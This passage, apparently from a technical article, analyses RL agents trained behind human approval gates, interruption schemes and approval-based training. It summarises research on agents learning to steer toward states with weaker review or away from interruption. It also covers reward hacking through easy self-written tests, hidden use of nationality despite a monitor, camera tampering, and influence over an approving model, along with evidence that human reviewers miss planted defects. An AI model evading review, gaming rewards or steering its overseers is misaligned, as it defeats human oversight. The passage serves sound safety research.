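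Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that their averaged MDP gives the right answer when random decisions to follow advice are independent over time. They list its relation to decisions that depend on one another over time as unknown. They also show that the best recommendations for a person who follows advice at a fixed rate $\theta$ maximise the worst-case return against a person who may choose any rate between $\theta$ and 1, whether that choice stays fixed or changes at every step. A cautious estimate of the approval rate therefore gives some protection against a reviewer whose behaviour is hard to model, at least where the rate has the same lower limit for all proposals.

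The reviewer may also adapt to the agent, for example by reading proposals less carefully after a long run of good ones. If a summary of past proposals is enough to describe this response, the designer can add that summary to the state. If the reviewer is learning and pursuing their own goals, the transition probabilities change as the reviewer's policy changes. Overman and Bayati therefore treat the human and the agent as two players in a Markov game, which extends the MDP to several decision-makers.

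The gated model also excludes a reviewer who judges the whole policy. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) consider a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation and blocks it in the real task if it misbehaves there. Approval then depends on what the agent would do in a different state. They note that a designer can treat an intervention as part of the transition dynamics only if the intervention depends on the policy's behaviour in the current state and not on the rest of the policy.

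### Logging proposed and executed actions

Each step behind a gate involves two actions, and the training log needs both of them along with the state, verdict, reward and next state. In robotics, *MILE* (2025), a method for learning from human interventions, records the robot's action and the human's action separately at every step. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, do the same for agents whose choices sometimes give way to random exploration. They distinguish the value of choosing an action from the value of executing it. For a gate, these are related by

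$$Q_g(s,a) = g(s,a)\,Q(s,a) + \big(1-g(s,a)\big)\,Q(s,b(s)) - f(s,a).$$

Shani and colleagues prove that the two values rank actions in the same order when the outside policy takes over with a fixed probability. The rankings also match for a gate whose approval rate and fee depend only on the state. *MILE* fits this case because its human decides whether to intervene without seeing the robot's action. But an approval reviewer sees the proposal, so the rankings can differ, as they did for the two proposals with approval rates of 30% and 90%.

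To learn correctly under the approval gate, the agent must credit the reward to its proposal. Suppose the reviewer approves only 4% of a class of claims. Each proposal then earns $0.04 \times 10 - 0.5 = -0.1$ on average, so the agent should not submit these claims. If the program credits the executed action instead, "pay" has an average reward of 9.5, while "leave unpaid" has an average below zero because it includes the fees for refused proposals. The agent therefore learns to prefer paying and keeps submitting claims at a loss.

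Langlois and Everitt prove a general version of this error for interventions without a fee. Q-learning that assigns credit to the executed actions converges to the values of the MDP without the gate, provided that every action continues to be executed in every state. The agent therefore learns to behave as if there were no reviewer. Policy-gradient methods can also learn badly from substituted actions, as PPO did in the quadrotor experiments.

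Executed actions are still needed to estimate what each action does in the environment, but the reviewer's choices can bias these estimates. In 100 proposals, the payment agent makes 74 payments, two of them wrongful, a rate of 2.7%. If the company removed the reviewer because of this figure, 20% of its payments would be wrongful. A log of proposals alone also understates the rate, since it shows two wrongful payments per 100 proposals. To find the true rate, the company has to keep the refused claims in the log and investigate a random sample of them, because they include 18 of the 20 wrongful claims.

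## How learning algorithms respond to an approval gate

Two agents trained behind the same approval gate can learn different policies. One stops making proposals that the reviewer usually refuses, while the other keeps making them. The outcome depends on whether the training log records the reward under the proposed or the executed action, and on which future actions the learning rule assumes.

### The modified-action MDP

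Langlois and Everitt analyse this problem with a modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP). This is an ordinary MDP with an added selection function $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. They call $\pi$ the virtual policy and the resulting distribution of executed actions the empirical policy. Without intervention, the two are the same.

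For a gate with approval probability $g(s,a)$ and fallback action $b(s)$, the selection function is

$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,g(s,a) + \mathbf{1}[a = b(s)] \sum_x \pi(x \mid s)\,\big(1 - g(s,x)\big).$$

The first term covers proposals of $a$ that the reviewer approves, and the second assigns every refused proposal to the fallback. If the payment agent always proposes payment, its empirical policy pays 74% of claims and leaves 26% unpaid.

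The gated dynamics include the reviewer's verdict in the transition probabilities, whereas a MAMDP leaves those probabilities unchanged and places the verdict between the policy and the action. A MAMDP can also describe supervisors who consider more than the current proposal, such as one who inspects the policy network's activations before letting the agent proceed. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) describes research on modified actions as the closest formal abstraction of temporary overrides in drone navigation.

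### Four learning objectives

In an ordinary MDP, several learning objectives lead to the same optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt show that these objectives can lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions.

Suppose the payment agent begins each round by choosing a desk. At the strict desk, it can propose a full payment, which earns 10 if approved and has a 30% chance of approval, or a partial payment, which earns 6 if approved and has a 90% chance. At the lenient desk, every payment earns 5 and goes through without review. Refused proposals earn nothing, and there are no fees or discounting. On average, proposing a full payment earns 3, proposing a partial one earns 5.4, and using the lenient desk earns 5.

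Reward maximisation searches for the policy with the highest return in practice. Evolution strategies do this by trying variations of a policy and moving towards those with higher returns. The returns already include the effect of refusals, so the agent accounts fully for the gate. It chooses the strict desk and proposes a partial payment.

Bellman optimality, the objective behind Q-learning, requires

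$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_x Q(s',x) \;\Big|\; s,a\Big].$$

Here $a$ is the executed action, the expectation is over the next state $s'$, and $x$ ranges over the actions possible there. The selection function doesn't appear in the equation, so the solution is the same as without a gate. The agent values the strict desk at 10, goes there and proposes full payments, which earn 3 on average.

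The other two objectives come from Sarsa, an algorithm that updates $Q(s,a)$ using the next action instead of the best possible one. Behind a gate, the next action could mean either the one the agent proposes or the one that runs. The virtual policy value uses the proposal:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a').$$

The gate is absent here too, so an agent that chooses the highest-value action ends up with the same policy as under Bellman optimality.

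The empirical policy value replaces $\pi(a' \mid s')$ with $\mathcal{P}_A(a' \mid \pi, s')$, the probability that $a'$ runs. The value of a future state then accounts for the refusals the agent will face there. But the agent still ranks its current options as if each were certain to run. At the strict desk, it would propose a full payment because 10 is more than 6. That proposal would bring it only 3 on average, so it chooses the lenient desk.

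| Objective | Allows for refusal of the current proposal | Allows for later refusals | Choice | Average earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Yes | Yes | Strict desk, partial payment | 5.4 |
| Bellman optimality | No | No | Strict desk, full payment | 3 |
| Virtual policy value | No | No | Strict desk, full payment | 3 |
| Empirical policy value | No | Yes | Lenient desk | 5 |

Q-learning that credits proposals instead of executed actions solves the gated MDP. It therefore makes the same choice as reward maximisation.

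Another problem with the empirical policy value is that sometimes no policy satisfies it. Langlois and Everitt give an example with one state and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent can take a reward of 2 and stop, lose 2 and stop, or take 1 and choose again. If its policy is certain to choose again, the supervisor substitutes the losing action. As long as the policy has any chance of doing something else, choosing again is worth more than 2, so the agent should always do it. But once it always does, the supervisor steps in and the value of choosing again falls to −0.8.

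### Incentives created by the gate

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives that a gate can create. An adversarial state incentive leads the agent towards states where the supervisor interferes less. An adversarial policy incentive leads it to shape its current choices or its policy so that the supervisor doesn't modify them. Reward maximisation creates both, and the empirical policy value creates only the state incentive. Bellman optimality and the virtual policy value create neither.

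They derive these incentives from influence diagrams, which show how decisions affect outcomes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) redraws the diagram because the original could suggest that the agent sees an override before it decides. The paper also questions reading incentives from such diagrams in general, since one diagram can fit systems with different incentives. It argues that the method is reliable only if the rules governing the rest of the system don't respond to other rules in the system. A reviewer who becomes stricter as the agent's policy changes would break this condition. This criticism affects the incentive labels, but not the results about which policies solve each equation, because those results don't rely on diagrams.

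### When the algorithms converge

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning on executed actions learns the values of the MDP without the gate. The proof applies to a table of values with suitable learning rates, and every action must continue to be executed in every state. Sarsa with virtual next actions converges to the same values if its policy also becomes greedy over time. Sarsa with empirical next actions converges whenever its equations have a solution.

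An approval gate makes it harder for an agent to try every action often enough to learn its value. Suppose the agent explores on 10% of steps, choosing at random between two proposals, and the reviewer approves one of them only 1% of the time. Exploration then runs that action about once in every 2,000 visits to the state. If the reviewer never approves the action, its estimated value never changes. If that estimate started out as the highest, the agent could keep proposing the action forever.

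The condition can also conflict with the purpose of the gate. To learn which policy would be best without a reviewer, the agent must take actions that the reviewer is there to stop. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not when an action could injure someone.

The theorem also assumes that the outcome of an action doesn't depend on why it ran. The payment reviewer breaks this assumption, since 2.7% of executed payments are wrongful, compared with 20% without review. An agent that learned costs from executed payments would wrongly estimate that paying every claim immediately stays within a budget of 0.05.

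### Experiments with modified actions

Langlois and Everitt tested Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa, and an evolution strategy in three small environments. In Simulation-Oversight, a supervisor first tests the agent in a simulation. In Off-Switch, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal. In Whisky-Gold, crossing a certain square makes 90% of the agent's later actions random.

Each algorithm had 100 training runs on Simulation-Oversight, each lasting 10 million steps. The paper is inconsistent about the other two environments, reporting both 10 and 15 runs and both 10 million and 100 million steps.

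Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignored the intervention in all three environments, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy adapted to it. Some learners adapted to maximise reward in ways the supervisor would not want. In Whisky-Gold, however, adapting was the right response, because the agent needed to avoid the square that would make its actions unreliable.

Ignoring the supervisor lowered the reward in Simulation-Oversight. The program's way of breaking ties made Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa start with the intended policy, which earned close to 2 per episode. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa then switched to a policy that the supervisor kept blocking, and their reward fell to about −3. Empirical Sarsa ended at about 1. The evolution strategy earned the most, but it needed orders of magnitude more training data. No algorithm's learned policy varied across the 100 runs.

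The results in Off-Switch were less stable. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa switched between strategies late in training, probably because of the fixed learning rate.

Earlier researchers had suggested that the important difference was between on-policy algorithms, which learn the value of the policy they follow, and off-policy ones, which can learn about another policy. The experiments contradict this explanation, since the two versions of Sarsa responded differently even though both are on-policy.

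The theorems don't cover policy-gradient methods, which include PPO. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, on a problem with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The selection function favoured whichever actions the policy was least likely to choose:

$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \frac{e^{-3\pi(a \mid s)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-3\pi(a' \mid s)}}.$$

Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the first action, so one of the other two actions usually ran instead, for an average reward of −0.46. The evolution strategy mostly chose the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the first two actions and earned −0.54, the lowest reward of any algorithm. It did not adapt successfully to the modification or learn the policy that would be best without it.

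This selection function is much more unusual than an approval gate. With an ordinary gate, if the designer logs the agent's proposals as its actions, a policy-gradient method computes the correct gradient for the gated MDP, so the agent should adapt to the reviewer. If the designer logs the executed actions instead, there is no comparable theorem.

### Safely interruptible agents

A supervisor's interventions can bias an agent even if its reward function is correct. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. Carrying boxes therefore earns an average of 0.5 per attempt, and the robot learns to stay indoors and sort.

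They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as part of its environment. In an MDP, the policy becomes

$$\mathrm{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

Here $I(s)$ is the probability of an attempt to interrupt the agent, $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is the policy it must then follow, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the attempt succeeds at step $t$. An approval gate differs from this scheme because the reviewer's decision can depend on the proposal. Langlois and Everitt's model covers both cases.

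An agent is safely interruptible if, even when people interrupt it during learning, its own policy becomes optimal for a world without further interruptions. More precisely, for any interruption rule $I$ and interruption policy $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$, this must hold for some sequence $\theta_t$ that approaches 1, where $\theta_t$ is the probability that an interruption succeeds at time $t$.

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to show that an agent maximising its return under interruptions doesn't meet this definition. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move on for a reward of 1. In the second state, it earns 1 for each step it remains, but an interruption sends it back to the first state with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, always staying in the first state is worth 1.8. Moving on is worth 2 without interruptions, but only 1.6 if they occur on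 half the steps in the second state. The agent therefore stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.

Q-learning is safely interruptible under the usual convergence conditions, but ordinary Sarsa isn't because it learns the value of the interrupted policy. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with Safe Sarsa, which updates its values using an action drawn from the agent's own policy. The same change distinguishes virtual from empirical Sarsa.

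The guarantee requires interruptions to fail sometimes so that the agent can continue exploring. One workable schedule is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, with exploration declining at a similar rate. With $c = 1$, about 7% of interruptions would fail after a million steps. Reducing $c$ to 0.1 would lower this to 0.7%, but the agent would explore the affected actions more slowly. Neither failure rate would be acceptable for an emergency stop, so a designer who needs every interruption to succeed cannot rely on this guarantee in states where interruptions prevent exploration.

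Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can operate in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They leave open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safe in this sense. They point out that an agent should prepare for some interruptions, such as a nightly shutdown at 2 a.m. An agent trained as if interruptions never happened would have no reason to finish or pause its work beforehand.

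### Deciding whether the agent should learn the gate

An agent that learns the gate as part of the environment's dynamics makes better use of review. In the desk example, it earns 5.4 instead of 3, and the reviewer refuses 10% of its proposals instead of 70%. It can also plan for refusals that would leave a task half finished.

However, this agent may learn to choose situations with weaker review. Suppose the reviewer at the strict desk becomes more careful and approves 80% of partial payments instead of 90%. The average return from partial payments there falls to 4.8, so the agent moves to the lenient desk, where nobody checks its payments. Tightening one gate can therefore reduce the share of payments that anyone reviews. The designer could prevent this by requiring review at both desks or by masking the lenient one. A cost budget that covers both desks would also discourage the move if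 unreviewed payments cause more harm.

An agent that learns as if there were no gate has no such incentive. It keeps choosing the strict desk however often the reviewer refuses its proposals. But it wastes proposals that the reviewer has to read. Langlois and Everitt call such agents arguably preferable in Simulation-Oversight, despite their low reward, because their blocked actions made the flaw in the reward function obvious.

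The choice also depends on whether the gate responds to past events. *Q-OIL* (2026) models a human supervisor with two functions, one for when to intervene and one for what to do. The paper collects data on real interventions, then adopts a model in which the decision to intervene depends on the agent's progress over time, not just its current state. A designer who includes such a gate in the dynamics must add that history to the state. Q-learning on executed actions doesn't need this addition if the history affects only which action runs and every action still runs often enough.

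Langlois and Everitt allow a modification to be treated as part of the transition dynamics only if the selection function depends on the policy solely through $\pi(s)$, its action probabilities in the current state. Simulation-Oversight fails this condition. An ordinary approval gate meets it, and because the gate treats each proposal separately, the gated MDP can keep the original actions. The three-action problem also meets the condition, but its selection function depends on the whole action distribution, so an equivalent MDP would need action distributions as its actions.

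Designers can choose, for each kind of modification, whether the agent learns from the action it proposed or the one that was executed. In Whisky-Gold, Q-learning would learn to avoid the dangerous square if the program recorded each action before randomising it. A payment agent could learn from its proposals when a bank's computer rejects a transfer, but from executed actions when a supervisor intervenes. The log must then record why each action changed.

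Even an agent with no incentive to avoid review needs a gate that it cannot alter, because the theorems concern what an algorithm learns in the limit, and the agent can behave unexpectedly before then. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends building shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as system-level privileges.

### Approval as a training signal

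*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes between forms of human oversight during training: taking control to prevent harm, correcting an action to provide an example for learning, and approving a change. Approval can also be a reward, where a person or model scores each action and the agent learns to earn higher scores.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use approval to discourage multi-step reward hacking, where an agent combines several actions to earn a high reward in a way its designers don't want. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to choose

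$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big[ r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \big],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent gets no credit for later rewards, which is equivalent to setting $\gamma = 0$. Any long-term planning therefore has to come from the overseer's judgement.

In the desk example, neither desk earns an immediate reward, so the overseer's score determines the agent's choice. If the overseer prefers the strict desk, the agent chooses it even if the lenient desk would earn more. At the strict desk, the agent can still learn to propose partial payments if the log attributes rewards to proposals. The agent therefore takes into account that its current proposal may be refused, but gains nothing from weaker review later. The reverse is true of the empirical policy value.

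Farquhar and colleagues prove a similar result with influence diagrams. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent could still benefit from persuading the overseer that a bad action is good.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Two of them used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode. Both methods received the same rewards in each environment, but ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the first step with the second step's reward.

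In the programming task, the model wrote ten test cases and then a program, and it was rewarded when the program passed those tests. Over ten training runs per method, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Under ordinary training, the model had learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. The researchers had instructed the model to start as a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve, which may have affected what it learned.

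In the loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Over five runs per method, agents given ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. MONA agents scored about as well as possible without that information. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, performance fell sharply for the ordinary agents but barely changed for the MONA agents.

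The monitor had little effect in this task. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results were broadly the same. The difference between the methods therefore came mainly from whether the final reward influenced the summary.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid where an agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera should end the episode after one box, but the agent can interfere with it and collect the reward twice. MONA avoided this strategy, while agents that planned further ahead learned it. With noise added to the approval scores, the agent had to plan over more steps to complete the task, but some planning lengths still gave good results without reward hacking.

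Approval worked only when it didn't depend on observed outcomes. In another version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the final decision, and the result served as the approval score for the summary. The agent learned to influence that copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. An overseer who scores proposals after seeing their results may therefore restore the incentives that MONA is meant to remove.

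*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaces the ideal overseer with a learned one. It trains one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict reward hacking, then uses the difference between their predictions as the approval reward. The quality of the training data matters because the agent will maximise this score, including any errors in it.

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, for example, a program could store the expected answer to each test. The method also gives up useful strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, and suggested increasing monitoring first. They developed it for future systems whose plans people may not be able to evaluate reliably.

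## Human reviewers: workload, errors and when to ask

An approval gate needs a person who has time to read each proposal and usually spots the bad ones. Deep reinforcement learning can take millions of steps, far more than anyone can check. Researchers have therefore tried to reduce the work by training a classifier to take over from the reviewer or by letting the agent ask only when a review is worth the reviewer's time.

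### A human who blocks actions, and a classifier that takes over

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried the first approach on three Atari games. A person watched a new agent play for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The program stored each state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.

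They then trained a neural network, the blocker, to predict these labels. It took over from the person for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. Missing a catastrophe was worse than stopping a safe action, so they set the blocker to intervene even when it predicted a fairly low probability of catastrophe.

Nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so "Trial without Error" chose one outcome in each of three games to count as a catastrophe. A person could prevent each of these outcomes at the last moment without being good at the game. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

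| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With the human, then the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | More than 10,000, or one per 200 frames | One per 10,000 frames |

The learned blocker sometimes failed, but it reduced the death rate in Road Runner by a factor of 50. Agents trained with it learned the games well, even though blocking changed the transition probabilities.

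Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were penalized heavily for each catastrophe but not blocked from causing one. These agents kept causing catastrophes at a low rate in all three games. In Pong, this happened because an agent that had learned to avoid the forbidden zone stopped seeing examples of the penalty, and further training made it forget what it had learned. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. The blocker therefore has to stay in place permanently.

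### The labour needed

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic proposals the blocker needs as training examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each such proposal. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the blocker needed 120 examples. This gives $0.8 \times 166 \times 120$ seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

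The total was low because a new agent tries catastrophic actions often. After 200,000 frames the agent had mostly learned to avoid them, and $\rho$ had risen to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. Training a blocker therefore takes more human time when the agent is safer, because the person has to watch more harmless actions to see each dangerous one.

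Harder games raise $\rho$ for another reason. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that this would take a year or more of human time, and concluded that their method would not scale to such games.

The same formula applies to a company that wants to train a classifier on its payment reviewer's decisions. Suppose the reviewer spends two minutes on each claim and the classifier needs 120 examples of wrongful claims. If one claim in five is wrongful, collecting them takes 20 hours. If one in 1,000 is wrongful, it takes 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. A classifier built on a modern pretrained model would probably need fewer examples, but each one would still take the reviewer longer to find when wrongful claims are rarer.

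Saunders and colleagues propose, as one remedy, calling the reviewer only when the agent approaches danger or enters an unfamiliar situation. The rule that decides when to call would then need to be as reliable as the reviewer, because no one would review a catastrophic action that the rule failed to flag.

### How many errors the payment budget allows

Let $m$ be the share of wrongful claims that the payment reviewer approves, which is 10% in the running example. If the agent proposes every claim and 20% are wrongful, the cost per claim is $0.2m$. The agent therefore stays within the budget of 0.05 only if $m$ is at most 25%.

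The agent has to propose fewer claims when the reviewer is less accurate. The table assumes that a mask blocks payment without review and that the reviewer still rejects 10% of rightful claims.

| Wrongful claims the reviewer approves | Cost if the agent proposes every claim | Largest share it can propose | Return per claim at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 100% | 6.90 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 100% | 7.20 |
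| 50% | 0.10 | 50% | 3.85 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 33% | 2.73 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 25% | 2.18 |

Errors raise the agent's return up to the threshold, because the agent earns 10 for wrongful payments too. Above the threshold, the return falls quickly. Without a reviewer, the agent could earn 2.5 within the budget by paying a quarter of claims at random. A reviewer who approves more than about 84% of wrongful claims is therefore worse than no reviewer, since the company still pays the fees and some claims are still wrongly rejected.

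The threshold also depends on the share of claims that are wrongful. If that share rose from 20% to 25%, the reviewer could approve only 20% of the wrongful ones. If it fell to 10%, the reviewer could approve half of them.

A company can measure $m$ by planting claims it knows are wrongful. If the reviewer rejects 11 planted claims out of 11, the 95% upper limit on $m$ is just under 25%. This assumes the planted claims are as hard to spot as real ones and the reviewer does not know about the test.

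### What reviewers of AI agents miss

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used planted errors to test people reviewing a coding agent's work. Each of the 36 participants received six short Python tasks. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read, edit or run it, or question the agent, before handing it in. In two of the six tasks, the code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

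Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the code they handed in at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most failures happened even though participants had reviewed the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but many of these checks could not have exposed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, but rerunning the supplied example would not. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, and in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

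An approval reviewer has an easier task in one respect, because they only need to recognise a problem, not fix it. But participants recognised only about 32 of the 71 defects. A payment reviewer who missed wrongful claims at the same rate, 55%, would bring the cost to 0.11 per claim, more than twice the budget. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions performed. In the second round, more of their checks led them to recognise the defect, though they did not check more often. Participants with more programming skill also did better, but experience with AI agents did not help.

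A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six participants were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive. If it is right, a long run of good proposals leaves reviewers less prepared to refuse a bad one.

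The tasks were short, the errors were artificial and nothing important depended on the result. One participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. On the other hand, a third of the tasks contained silent defects, and a reviewer who sees them much less often might be less alert.

### How developers oversee agents at work

Interviews suggest that professionals take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most of them used software agents daily. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before a task, planning it with the agent, watching the agent work and reviewing the result.

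The developers rarely watched the agent work. Many put their effort into the plan and broke large tasks into small ones that were easier to check. When they reviewed the result, some treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the changes, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on them to know how the code worked.

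Each correction also adds to the workload. Developers said that after asking an agent to fix one problem, they had to review all the code again in case the agent had changed something else. An approval gate that lets the agent revise and resubmit has the same drawback.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work, not laziness. Their sample cannot show how common each shortcut is, because 12 of the 17 developers they interviewed worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Agents have also taken on longer tasks since the interviews.

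### Approval rates and approval fatigue

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which people who have to approve many commands stop paying close attention to them. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

A high approval rate does not prove that people approve carelessly. If only 3% of commands were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 97%, and Anthropic notes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. In the payment example, however, 20% of claims are wrongful, so a reviewer who approved 97% of all claims would let through at least 17 of every 20 wrongful ones. The approval rate is informative only if one knows roughly what share of proposals should be refused.

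Tests with known dangerous commands avoid this problem. Hyrax, a website for software developers, reports that people in Anthropic's test caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier that can replace manual approval caught 89%, and its rate did not fall as the session went on.

If the payment reviewer missed wrongful claims as often as these testers missed dangerous commands, the company would do slightly better without a reviewer. But Anthropic ran the test on its own product and used the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The catch rates also don't show how often the classifier blocked safe commands, which matters to anyone who has to use it.

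Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of individual prompts. This difference fits the interviews, in which developers reported putting much of their effort into planning, though plans may simply contain more to object to. When human attention is limited, asking reviewers to approve a few plans may use it better than asking them to approve many single steps. The system must then check that the agent keeps to the approved plan.

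### When a review is worth its price

If reviewers have limited attention, the agent needs a rule for when to ask. Suppose the payment agent can estimate the probability $w$ that a particular claim is wrongful, and the company sets a price of 50 on each wrongful payment. With the original reviewer, who approves 90% of rightful claims and 10% of wrongful ones, the three actions are worth

$$\begin{aligned}
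\text{pay at once:} \quad & 10 - 50w, \\
\text{propose:} \quad & -0.5 + 10\,\big[0.9(1-w) + 0.1w\big] - 50 \times 0.1w = 8.5 - 13w, \\
\text{refuse:} \quad & 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Proposing is better than paying at once when $w$ is above 4%, and better than refusing when $w$ is below 65%. The agent should therefore pay the safest claims itself, refuse the most doubtful ones and ask about those in between.

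The range depends on the reviewer. If they approved 60% of wrongful claims, a proposal would be worth $8.5 - 33w$, and the agent should ask only when $w$ is between 9% and 26%. It should then refuse many claims that it would send to a better reviewer.

A higher fee for each review also narrows the range in which the agent should ask. With the original reviewer and a fee of 3 instead of 0.5, the agent should ask when $w$ is between 11% and 46%. If each request makes the reviewer a little less careful with the next, the fee should reflect that as well as the reviewer's time, or the agent will ask too often.

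An agent that cannot tell claims apart can still use the reviewer selectively. Suppose every claim has a 20% chance of being wrongful. Paying at once earns 10 and leads to 0.2 wrongful payments per claim on average, while proposing earns 6.9 and leads to 0.02. The best policy within the budget proposes five claims in six and pays the sixth at once, for a return of about 7.4. The multiplier is $(10 - 6.9)/(0.2 - 0.02)$, or about 17, which is the penalty per wrongful payment at which proposing and paying at once are equally good. The budget alone allows some unreviewed payments, so a company that wants none still needs the mask.

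### The Oversight Game

These calculations treat the reviewer's behaviour as fixed. In Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game, the human also chooses how to act. A pretrained agent proposes an action at each step, and a separate policy decides whether to "play", which runs the action, or "ask". At the same time, the human decides whether to "trust" the agent or "oversee" it. The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action runs.

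In their first experiment, both players share one reward. They lose 50 if an unsafe action runs, 0.1 if the agent asks and 0.1 if the human oversees. When the agent proposes an unsafe action, the shared rewards are as follows, excluding a small penalty per step.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome is for the agent to ask and the human to oversee. But if the human always trusts, asking adds 0.1 to the loss and has no benefit, and the same is true of overseeing if the agent always plays. "Play and trust" is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, even though the unsafe action runs every time.

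The worse equilibrium, in which the agent never asks and the human never oversees, is fragile. Asking becomes worthwhile once the human oversees with a probability above 0.2%, and overseeing becomes worthwhile once the agent asks that often. Players who start out choosing at random will therefore usually learn to cooperate. They would be much more likely to settle on the worse equilibrium if harm reduced the payoff only slightly more than a review does.

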